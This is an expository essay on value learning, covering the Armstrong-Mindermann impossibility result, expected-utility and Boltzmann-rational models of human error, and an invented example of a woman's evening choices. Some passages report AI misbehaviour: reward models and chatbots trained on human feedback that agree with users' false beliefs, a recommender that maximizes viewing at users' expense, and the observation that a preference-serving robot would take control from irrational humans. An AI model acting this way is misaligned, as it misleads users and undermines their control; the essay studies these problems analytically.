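# Choosing an Idealized Reasoner as the Standard for Correcting Human Choices in Value Learning

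## Why learning values requires a standard of good choice

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person values from their behaviour, statements or feedback, so that a machine can act on it. The result is usually a utility function, which machine-learning researchers call a reward function. It gives every outcome a number for how much the person values it. Economists have estimated such functions from sequences of choices since the 1980s, and computer scientists have done so since 2000, calling it inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Companies that train language models on human ratings use a looser version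 of the idea. They assume that the preferences raters express reflect what the raters intend, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that raters make systematic mistakes.

All these methods need an assumption about how well people choose. A driver who takes the slow road may like the scenery or may have misjudged the traffic. The trip looks the same in the data either way, but a navigation system ought to respond differently in the two cases.

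A person's policy describes what they would do in every situation. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the person's utility function into that policy. An error model describes how the person's actual choices depart from what they should choose given their values. Any error model presupposes a standard, which is an ideal chooser we can use to judge whether an actual choice is correct or mistaken.

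In an invented case, Ana watches videos on seven of ten similar evenings and practises the piano on the other three. Every Sunday she says she wants to practise. Nothing an observer could see about the evenings explains why she does one or the other. A machine meant to help Ana with her evenings has to work out what she values from this record.

### Why a perfect model only imitates

More data may not be enough to learn what a human wants. In a thought experiment by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a machine has unlimited computation and the human's complete policy, given as a lookup table of what the human would do after any sequence of observations. The machine must find any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, because every real system faces a harder one, and he considers it wide open.

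A complete table for Ana contains the videos, the piano and the Sunday remarks, so a machine that used it to act in her place would put on a video seven evenings in ten and say on Sunday that it wanted to practise. More accuracy would not help, because the table is already exact. To serve Ana better than she serves herself, the machine has to depart from the table, and it needs an error model to identify which parts of the policy to discard as mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Rohin Shah similarly argues in *What is ambitious value learning?* that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a utility function that captured what people care about would let a more capable optimizer exceed it.

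The usual training methods do not supply the error model either. They favour whichever model predicts better, so two error models that predict the same choices score equally well even if they disagree about which choices are good. Christiano grants that crude error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one point to another, where people act fairly rationally and err in simple ways, but this does not extend to designing a city or running a company. A principled study of the brain might not help much, because the brain, Christiano thinks, most likely optimizes something like reproductive success, which is not what value learning aims to find.

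Imitation can still be useful, since a machine that matched a good surgeon would be worth having. The argument applies when people want a machine to do better than the person it learned from.

### The impossibility result

Christiano's argument does not rule out a cleverer method that extracts the error model from the policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ruled out any such method that uses only the policy.

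They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is a function that takes a reward function as input and returns a policy. Write π for the policy that the person actually follows. A pair is compatible with π when p(R) = π, that is, when someone with those values and that way of planning would behave exactly as the person does. Their Theorem 1 has two halves:

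- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p that can produce π at all, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The first half of the theorem holds because a planner can return π for every reward function, including R. The second half only restates what it means for p to be able to produce π.

So behaviour alone does not restrict R. Ana could love the piano, hate it, or care intensely about the colour of her curtains, and for each of these there is a planner that would produce the same record of behaviour.

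Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but its practical consequence is serious. Regret is the gap between what the best policy would achieve under R and what the machine's policy achieves. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, they show that for any policy the machine might follow, some R makes its regret at least half the worst regret possible for any policy under any reward function. A machine that assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out high regret by acting cautiously.

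Specialists already knew of a milder ambiguity that arises even when the expert never errs. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour determines the reward function only up to a potential. One can assign an arbitrary number to each situation and add the discounted change in that number to the reward for each step. Over a whole course of action, the additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting point, so the best policy stays the same. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove much of the ambiguity about its reward. This does not resolve the ambiguity in Theorem 1, because a planner that ignores its input can do so in every environment.

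### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, and scientists normally deal with contrived hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that works here. They measured complexity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object, and considered three degenerate pairs that all fit the policy perfectly. We can apply these pairs to Ana by treating each of the ten evenings as a separate situation, so that her policy is a fixed list.

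| Planner | Reward function | Ana under this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She values nothing and just behaves as she does |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wanted every evening exactly as it went |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She disliked every evening as it went and chose it anyway |

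For any compatible pair, running p on R yields the policy in one short step, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it cannot be much more complex than the policy. The complexity of all three degenerate pairs is therefore within a small constant of the minimum, at least in any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. Counting running time as well as program length does not change the result much.

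Simplicity also cannot reliably distinguish a person who pursues R from one who values the exact opposite of R and consistently acts against her own values. A sensible pair (p, R) of planner and reward function produces the same behaviour as a pair that reverses the reward function to −R and uses a planner that treats −R as p treats R. The second pair's description is longer by only about two minus signs.

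To show that a preference for simplicity actively misleads, Armstrong and Mindermann also need to show that the sensible pair, the one people would accept as separating values from errors, is appreciably more complex than the degenerate ones. They offer arguments and a conjecture for this, but no proof. One argument concerns anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to shift judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each price was due to bias, and why the bias was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is irrational also vary between cultures, and a person may reverse theirs after hearing an argument.

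These points are insufficient because a pair can be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy, if the brain contains something like a planner and something like a reward function. The pair's complexity matters only relative to the shortest alternative, and nobody has measured that. Even so, the sign problem remains, because the reversed pair's complexity is within a constant of the sensible pair's, and the theorem does not determine which pair is shorter.

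Examining how a person's brain works might help identify her values where her behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls. She may want money and believe, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and believe, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. Both explanations fit her move, but her algorithm would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. Reading the algorithm would therefore show which explanation is right, provided that the variable named after Bob's behaviour actually represents it. Brains don't have named variables, so anyone who reads one has to make assumptions about what its states mean.

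### Normative assumptions

People regularly guess at one another's values, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observing behaviour alone. They compare this to Hume's point that we cannot conclude what ought to be from a description of what is without further premises.

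Many such assumptions are too familiar to notice. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions concern how to rank a person's preferences, for instance by putting moral values above tastes, or how to idealize them, for instance by removing unconscious prejudice.

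Ana's Sunday remarks about what she wants don't solve this problem by themselves, because speaking is behaviour and the lookup table already includes it. Without further assumptions, a machine can treat "I want to practise" as just something Ana does on Sundays, like making coffee. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, illustrates the general point with a dishonest politician's speech, which a listener can predict without believing any of it. Treating Ana's remark as testimony about her values is a normative assumption, and so is treating what she does in the evenings as better evidence. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests using both kinds of evidence, because differences between what people do and what they approve of may reveal bias. Martin adds that someone would still have to label what counts as a bias, though perhaps less often.

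How many assumptions a machine would need is an open question. A commenter on an earlier post by Armstrong thought a few obvious ones might be enough. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which is evidence against the anti-rational reading of human behaviour. Armstrong replied that each such fact rules out some reward functions but leaves a vast number, so anyone who keeps adding facts ends up writing the correct reward function by hand. In the 2020 post he describes a hopeful scenario, in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences let an algorithm interpret the whole psychological literature, and a gloomy one, in which biases and preferences are so entangled that the labels never generalize. He rejects the idea that the impossibility result proves nobody can know what anyone wants.

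Assumptions also differ in how much they let a machine learn about a person's values. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice approaches zero over time, the observer can learn to pick well for the viewer but has no guarantee of learning how much better one film is than another. The observer can learn those differences under a stronger assumption, that the viewer's choice probabilities settle into a known mathematical relation to how much they value each film.

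Adopting an ideal chooser means making many normative assumptions at once, because it determines how every choice is judged. The candidates include a consistent maximizer of expected utility, a noisy maximizer, a planner with false beliefs or shifting priorities, a reasoner who makes the best use of limited thought, and the person on reflection. These candidates lead to different conclusions about Ana. The field also has not settled on how to handle imperfect choosers. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who reason within limits, and conclude that strong prior assumptions about rewards and beliefs are unavoidable.

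### Predicting, judging and overriding

Researchers use ideal choosers to predict what people will do, to judge whether those people chose well, and to justify doing something other than what they chose. Success at prediction is the easiest to check, but it doesn't show that an ideal chooser is suited to the other two uses.

Records of a person's choices cannot by themselves show which choices were mistakes. Economics and machine learning often assume that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value, but this formula can be interpreted in two ways. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option and only looks erratic because the analyst cannot see everything the person sees. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same rule as a suboptimal planner. If a driver takes a slower road, the first interpretation is that the driver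 had a reason missing from the data, and the second is that the driver made a mistake. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, warns that two methods may produce the same policy while giving different meanings to reward and to random shocks.

Gorman and Armstrong used a simulation to measure the difference between predicting people and serving them. A recommender picks one video a day for each user from 1,000. Five features of each video correspond to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five to the user's irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The user watches to the end with probability exp(−Δ<sub>R</sub>² − Δ<sub>p</sub>²), where Δ<sub>R</sub> is the distance between video and user on the preference features and Δ<sub>p</sub> is the distance on the others. The value to the user is 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>², compared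 with zero for spending the time on something else. A recommender that knew everything about the users and maximized completed videos got about 77 percent of them watched, at an average value to the user of about −2.4. One that always chose the video the user would prefer got about 46 percent watched, at an average value of about +3.

The simulation shows how large the gap can be, but not how large it is for real viewers. It can measure the gap only because Gorman and Armstrong decided beforehand which five features were preferences. The two distances enter the formula for watching in the same way, so an observer with only the viewing record would have no grounds for calling one set of features values and the other weaknesses.

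Even if someone has made that judgement correctly, what to do about it is a separate question. The word "override" tends to obscure this distinction, because overriding a choice can mean discarding it as evidence of what the person values, or acting otherwise than the person chose. A machine that gave no weight to Ana's seven video evenings when estimating her values, but played the video whenever she asked, would override her choices only in the evidential sense. A video service that cut her off at the end of a free trial would override her choice in the practical sense without any theory of her values.

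Whether an intervention thwarts a person can depend on the decomposition. Armstrong's earlier post describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing a different button. The agent's complete algorithm is consistent with the switch having coerced the agent, freed it from a constraint, or changed what it likes.

Under Armstrong and Mindermann's technical definition, a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their policy leads to high regret. Manipulative advertising is a mild example. The definition has no neutral default, so a machine that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding their reward function. They observe that, by the same reasoning, a robot that best served human preferences would take control away from an irrational human. They note that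 their formalism does not yet capture self-determination.

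## The Bayesian expected-utility maximizer

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Its ideal chooser has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. When she gets new evidence, she updates them by Bayes' rule, so her new probability for a hypothesis is her old probability for the hypothesis and the evidence together, divided by her old probability for the evidence. She then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

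The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. She assigns utility 5 to carrying the umbrella in any weather, 0 to getting wet and 10 to walking dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If she had instead rated the same three outcomes 4, 2 and 8, taking it would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it. Both sets of numbers rank the outcomes in the same order, so applying the theory requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

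### The representation theorems

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 where such numbers could come from. They started with a person's preferences between lotteries and assumed four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
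- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third thing.

Her preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique once its zero and unit are chosen, as with a temperature scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

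Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived them from preferences, along with utilities. Someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize presumably thinks heads is more likely. If her preferences over a rich enough set of such bets obey Savage's axioms, they determine a single probability function and a utility function.

Value learning needs a way to infer both beliefs and values from choices. The theorem provides one only by fixing the planner in advance, so it does not escape Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility similarly points out that if we can represent someone as maximizing expected utility with coherent beliefs, we can also represent them as failing to maximize it with incoherent ones. Using the theorem to identify someone's actual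 beliefs and values therefore requires a further argument that the first description is the true one.

### A money pump

The theorems also don't explain why anyone should obey the axioms. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends the axioms by showing how people who violate them can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

A new professor in 1955 holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, since the higher rank costs her only $500 each time. But she prefers C to A, since $1,000 is a lot of money. The dean offers to replace A with C for $20, and she accepts. She then pays him $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer.

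A professor who saw all this coming would stop after the first trade. Gustafsson therefore constructs a pump that works on people with foresight. Put in terms of the dean, it has up to three offers, all announced beforehand, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

1. She may keep A for a fee of $20.
2. If she refuses, she may swap A for B.
3. If she refuses again, she may swap A for C.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A and pays nothing. But she reasons backwards. At the third offer she would take C, which she prefers to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, so she would take B. Refusing the first offer means getting B, and she prefers A minus $20 to that, so she pays the $20.

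The argument assumes that her choice at each point depends only on what she can still get. If she could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to that, she would lose nothing. Gustafsson argues against this reply, and much of the dispute about money pumps is about whether it works. But even a fully successful pump shows only that her three preferences are inconsistent, and reversing any one of them would break the cycle.

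### Assuming the standard or enforcing it

A value learner can use this standard in two ways, with opposite effects.

A value-learning system can assume that people are already Bayesian expected-utility maximizers. It then treats no choice as a mistake, and its only task is to find beliefs and utilities under which each choice maximized the person's expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds this assumption, usually with some random noise added, throughout inverse reinforcement learning and training on human feedback.

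The assumption still allows for mistakes about facts. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines Ben taking a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. A learner that already knows he hates anchovies can infer that he misread it. The learner can also infer values that nobody has displayed. If Miriam gets a flu shot, and the learner knows she believes the shot prevents flu, it can infer that she wants to avoid flu and use that to predict her attitude to other ways of avoiding it. This may be the best practical argument for the standard, because most of what people care about never comes up in their recorded choices.

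Taking every choice at face value can also lead a learner to infer very strange values. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, uses coin flips to illustrate a result that the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000. Suppose someone would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110, however rich she was. If she maximizes expected utility, she must also refuse a flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum. Few people would refuse every such bet, but a learner that doesn't count her refusals of the smaller bet as mistakes has to infer that she would.

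Alternatively, the learner can hold people to the standard. Every violation of the axioms then involves an error, so the learner has to discard at least one choice as evidence. Ahmed's book review *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* separates the two uses for transitivity, which is plausibly false as a description of what people choose but much easier to defend as a requirement of rationality.

### The Allais paradox

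The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known violation in 1953. In one common version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets, and the gambles pay as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

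Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because they don't want to risk a certain million. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. Each choice seems sensible, but no utility function fits both preferences.

Suppose $0 has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1, and $5 million has utility v. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires 1 > 0.10v + 0.89, which means v < 1.1. Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 requires 0.10v > 0.11, which means v > 1.1. These requirements conflict because of independence. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one chooses, so they should not affect the choice. Without those tickets, the two pairs are identical.

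Reversing either choice restores consistency, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one reversal over the other. Which choice is reversed matters to anyone acting on the person's behalf. For example, a machine might have to choose for her between a sure million and a 10-in-11 chance of five million. If it discards her choice of gamble 1 as evidence, it infers that v is above 1.1 and takes the chance. If it discards her choice of gamble 4 instead, it infers that v is below 1.1 and takes the sure million.

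Gustafsson has a money pump for these preferences as well. A person gets gamble 3 if a fair coin lands heads and gamble 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, a trader will offer to replace gamble 3 with gamble 4, or gamble 2 with gamble 1, for two small fees. She would accept in either case. Before the toss, however, she has a 5 percent chance of $5 million, a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing, with or without the swaps. So she pays one fee in advance to avoid the offers, although she could have refused everything for free. The pump counts against holding both preferences together, but it gives no reason to reject one rather than the other.

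Savage made the common choices when he first saw the problem, then convinced himself that he had made an error. Experiments can test whether other people react the same way. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021) examined the structure of his reasoning and concluded that it does not support the idea that behavioural scientists can identify and counteract errors in other people's choices. An observer who has only the two choices and the axioms cannot determine which preference Savage should give up, although Savage could decide this for himself.

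### Redescribing the outcomes

Perhaps neither choice is a mistake. Someone who chooses gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 gave up a certain million and will deeply regret it. The philosopher John Broome and others suggest describing that outcome as "$0 and regret". The two pairs of gambles are then no longer identical when tickets 12 to 100 are ignored.

If the regret lowers the utility of $0 by d in the first choice, that choice requires v < 1.1 + 0.1d, while the second still requires v > 1.1. Both choices are therefore consistent if d is large enough. For someone to whom five million is worth 1.2 times as much as one million, d must exceed 1, so the regret must be worse than going without a million dollars. If five million is worth twice as much, d must exceed 9. Some people may dread regret that much, but a learner should require evidence of it beyond the two choices it is trying to explain.

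The larger difficulty is that every violation can be explained away in the same way. The professor could insist that "A minus $20, when I could have had A for free" is a different outcome from A minus $20, and one that she likes less than B. She would then refuse the dean's first offer and avoid the money pump while keeping her cyclic preferences. If any difference in circumstances can make a new outcome, no pattern of choices violates the axioms, and we cannot use the theory to identify mistakes.

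Expected utility theory needs a rule for when two outcomes count as different. Broome distinguishes them only if a rational person may prefer one to the other, and Gustafsson adopts a close variant. Either rule requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, which the theory was supposed to avoid. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), Broome describes a moderate Humean, who thinks that no single preference can be irrational but that some patterns of preference are. He argues that this position fails because, without some limit on single preferences, the rules about patterns exclude nothing.

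*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate Humean view that decision theory assumes the description of a problem captures what matters to the person, and has no bearing on whether that description is legitimate. This may save the philosophical position, but a value learner still needs a way to choose the description. Whether or not it counts regret as part of an outcome, it makes a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

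### Risk-weighted utility

Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* keeps the same outcomes but changes the rule for combining them. People can be cautious for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares more about the worst case. Expected utility theory has to treat both drinkers as getting less from the second cup than from the first, which is false of the one who cares more about the worst case.

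Buchak's rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each step up in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's r gives proportionally less weight to gains that she is less likely to get. Take r(p) = p² and v = 2:

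| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Both common choices are rational by this standard, so a learner that adopts it has no reason to discard either. In *Risk and Rationality*, a review of the book, Briggs (2015) notes that Buchak offers the theory as a rival account of ideal rationality, not as a description of how people choose. If Buchak is right, a machine that "corrected" an Allais chooser would override a legitimate attitude to risk.

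Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can, which Buchak denies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, object that Buchak's theory applies only when the outcomes are fully specified, and that it then has trouble accommodating the common Allais choices. A million dollars is not a fully specified outcome, since what it leads to is uncertain. Another objection is that someone who follows Buchak's rule sometimes has reason to refuse free evidence before a decision, whereas someone who maximizes expected utility never does. The dispute remains unsettled, and a learner has to choose between the theories before it can decide whether people who make the Allais choices err.

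### Whether anyone ought to maximize expected utility

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that expected utility is the right norm even for ideal reasoners. They start with completeness. A person might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither and yet not regard them as equally good, which they call a preferential gap. Gustafsson argues that such gaps make her vulnerable to a money pump. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following Elliott Thornley, that she can escape it by never accepting anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. That rule makes her choice depend on options she can no longer get, and Gustafsson's argument assumes that a rational person's choices don't. But taking into account what one has turned down hardly seems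 like a failure of reason, so a violation of completeness is weak evidence of a mistake.

Maximizing expected utility can also be computationally infeasible. For a large class of utility functions, no known method can find, in a reasonable time, choices that satisfy the axioms. A defender can fairly reply that a correct choice exists even if nobody can compute it, just as a sum has a correct answer even if nobody can work it out. But a learner that relies on this reply will treat many choices as mistakes even though no human could have improved them.

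A learner can also infer little from coherence. Even an agent that does nothing maximizes some utility function, such as one that ranks doing nothing highest. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner likewise fits any behaviour, because it can be paired with a reward function that favours whatever the agent does.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the deepest problem to be that the theory does not explain where preferences should come from. It covers how people should pursue their ends and is compatible with almost any ends. So when someone's preferences conflict, the theory provides no reason to keep one and drop another. Some would call this neutrality a strength, since a machine using the standard would not impose aims of its own.

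### Ana's evenings

Ana chooses between the same two outcomes on each of the ten evenings, so whether a choice is a mistake depends only on her utility for a video and her utility for practising. If the two utilities are equal, either choice is permissible on any evening, and she makes no mistakes. If the video has higher utility, the three piano evenings are mistakes, and if practising does, the seven video evenings are. The axioms don't imply that her more frequent choice is correct, and they include no rule for weighing her Sunday remarks against what she does on the other days.

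Indifference can be tested. If Ana really didn't mind which she did, a small treat for practising should make her choose the piano every evening. If she kept mixing as before, she would not be indifferent. She might have a preferential gap, in which case mixing could still be reasonable, or she might value variety and be choosing among whole weeks instead of single evenings. If neither is true, some of her choices are mistakes, and the theory doesn't determine whether they are the seven or the three.

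## The noisy chooser

A perfect maximizer alternates between videos and the piano only if she is indifferent between them. Most value-learning systems relax this by assuming that people usually choose the better option and sometimes slip at random. Such a person is Boltzmann-rational, and she chooses option a with probability

P(a) = exp(αU(a)) / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp(αU(b)).

Here U(a) is the utility of option a to her, the sum runs over all her options, and α is her precision. If α is 0 she chooses at random, and as α increases she comes closer to always choosing the best option. The ideal chooser is still a maximizer, but the formula adds an error model that treats every departure from the ideal as noise.

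### Origins and use

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive strength, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. Setting the strength to exp(αU) gives the Boltzmann formula. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the version for two options in 1952, as a way to score items from paired comparisons.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula in a different way in 2008, with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They modelled a person who pursues reward but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. Entropy measures how random a set of probabilities is. For a single choice, the probabilities that maximize expected utility plus 1/α times their entropy are those given by the Boltzmann formula. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022)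 treats the two models as equivalent, though they can give different probabilities when one choice leads to another.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the formula to neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and picked the clip they preferred. A network learned to assign rewards so that the formula, applied to the two clips' total rewards, predicted these picks. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

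Developers of language models now use the same method on pairs of written answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the canonical way to build a reward model and a useful approximation of human preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also treats it as standard, but warns that its assumptions often fail. These include the assumptions that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, and that it doesn't matter which rater made a comparison.

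### The case for assuming noise

The formula gives every choice some probability, so a mistake shifts the estimate a little without ruling out the person's true utility function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learner that instead assumes perfect choice is no longer guaranteed to identify the best actions correctly if the person departs from optimality in any way. The formula is also easy to compute with, because for two options it is ordinary logistic regression, which engineers can fit to millions of comparisons.

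Mistakes also become rarer as more depends on them. The odds of choosing a over b are exp(α(U(a) − U(b))), so doubling the difference in utility squares the odds. Someone who picks the better of two options 70 percent of the time would pick it 84 percent of the time if the difference were twice as large, and 97 percent if it were four times as large. This seems right for many decisions, since people confuse a good flat with a slightly better one more often than with a terrible one. But Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, because they thought that human error does not fall to zero however large the difference is.

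Noise can even help the learner, because how often a noisy chooser picks each option shows how much more she likes one than the other. A perfect maximizer who always watches videos shows only that she likes them better. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some two-option problems perfect choices reveal nothing about which of many utility functions a person has, while the full choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person identify the function exactly. The observer has to know α, because the probabilities depend only on α multiplied by the utilities.

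The formula is an odd model of human error, though. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that someone who followed it exactly would have to know the precise value of every option. She would work out every value correctly and then choose partly at random. People who err because the values are hard to work out are making a different kind of mistake.

### Frequent choices and systematic errors

Since α is positive, the odds of a over b exceed 1 exactly when U(a) is greater than U(b). In any one situation, the learner therefore assigns the highest utility to the option a person chooses most often, and can count only her less frequent choices as mistakes. If she usually gets a particular decision wrong, the learner treats the error as one of her values.

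*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into an exact condition. Suppose a person takes every available action at least occasionally. Then a learner using the formula correctly identifies the best actions if and only if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern.

There are two qualifications. A learner that assumes the same few features matter everywhere may infer from choices in other situations that the most frequent choice in this one is not the best. And in the maximum-entropy version, people favour actions that keep many options open. Suppose one action leads to an outcome worth 1, and another leads to a choice among three outcomes worth 0.9 each. With a precision of 1, the maximum-entropy chooser takes the second action about 73 percent of the time, although the first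 is better. A learner using that version would correct for this, but it would still treat any other systematic error as something people value.

Chatbots that agree too readily with their users may be an example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the case where raters tend to prefer answers that endorse a user's false belief. The reward model learns to score agreement above correction, and a language model trained to maximize that score agrees more. If the formula can match the raters' probabilities, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one is positive.

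Log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. If agreement wins 60 percent of the time in nine pairs of answers and 1 percent of the time in a tenth, its average log-odds are slightly negative, so correction gets the higher average reward. The more popular kind of answer can therefore get the lower average reward, even though the more popular answer in each pair always gets the higher one.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers had a language model produce several answers and kept the highest-scoring one,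 agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The experiment shows that a bias toward agreement exists and that optimization amplifies it, but it does not trace the bias in these reward models back to their raters. Shapira and colleagues can call the bias an error because they know the true answers, whereas a learner with only the comparisons would conclude that people like to be agreed with.

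Keeping the learner uncertain about the reward does not solve this. Dragan (2024) says in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that systematically biased feedback still leads to badly wrong inferences. One of her examples is a person who wants to be free of an addiction but in the moment approves of responses that feed it.

For Ana, odds of 7 to 3 mean that α(U(video) − U(piano)) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Her choices determine only this product, so a small preference with high precision fits as well as a large one with low precision. Either way, the video is better and the three piano evenings are mistakes. The learner still uses them as evidence, since without them it would infer a larger gap. But a machine that chose for her would play a video every evening, overriding those three choices. Ten evenings are weak evidence, because an indifferent person would produce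 a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. A thousand evenings in the same proportion would remove that doubt, but the piano evenings would still count as mistakes.

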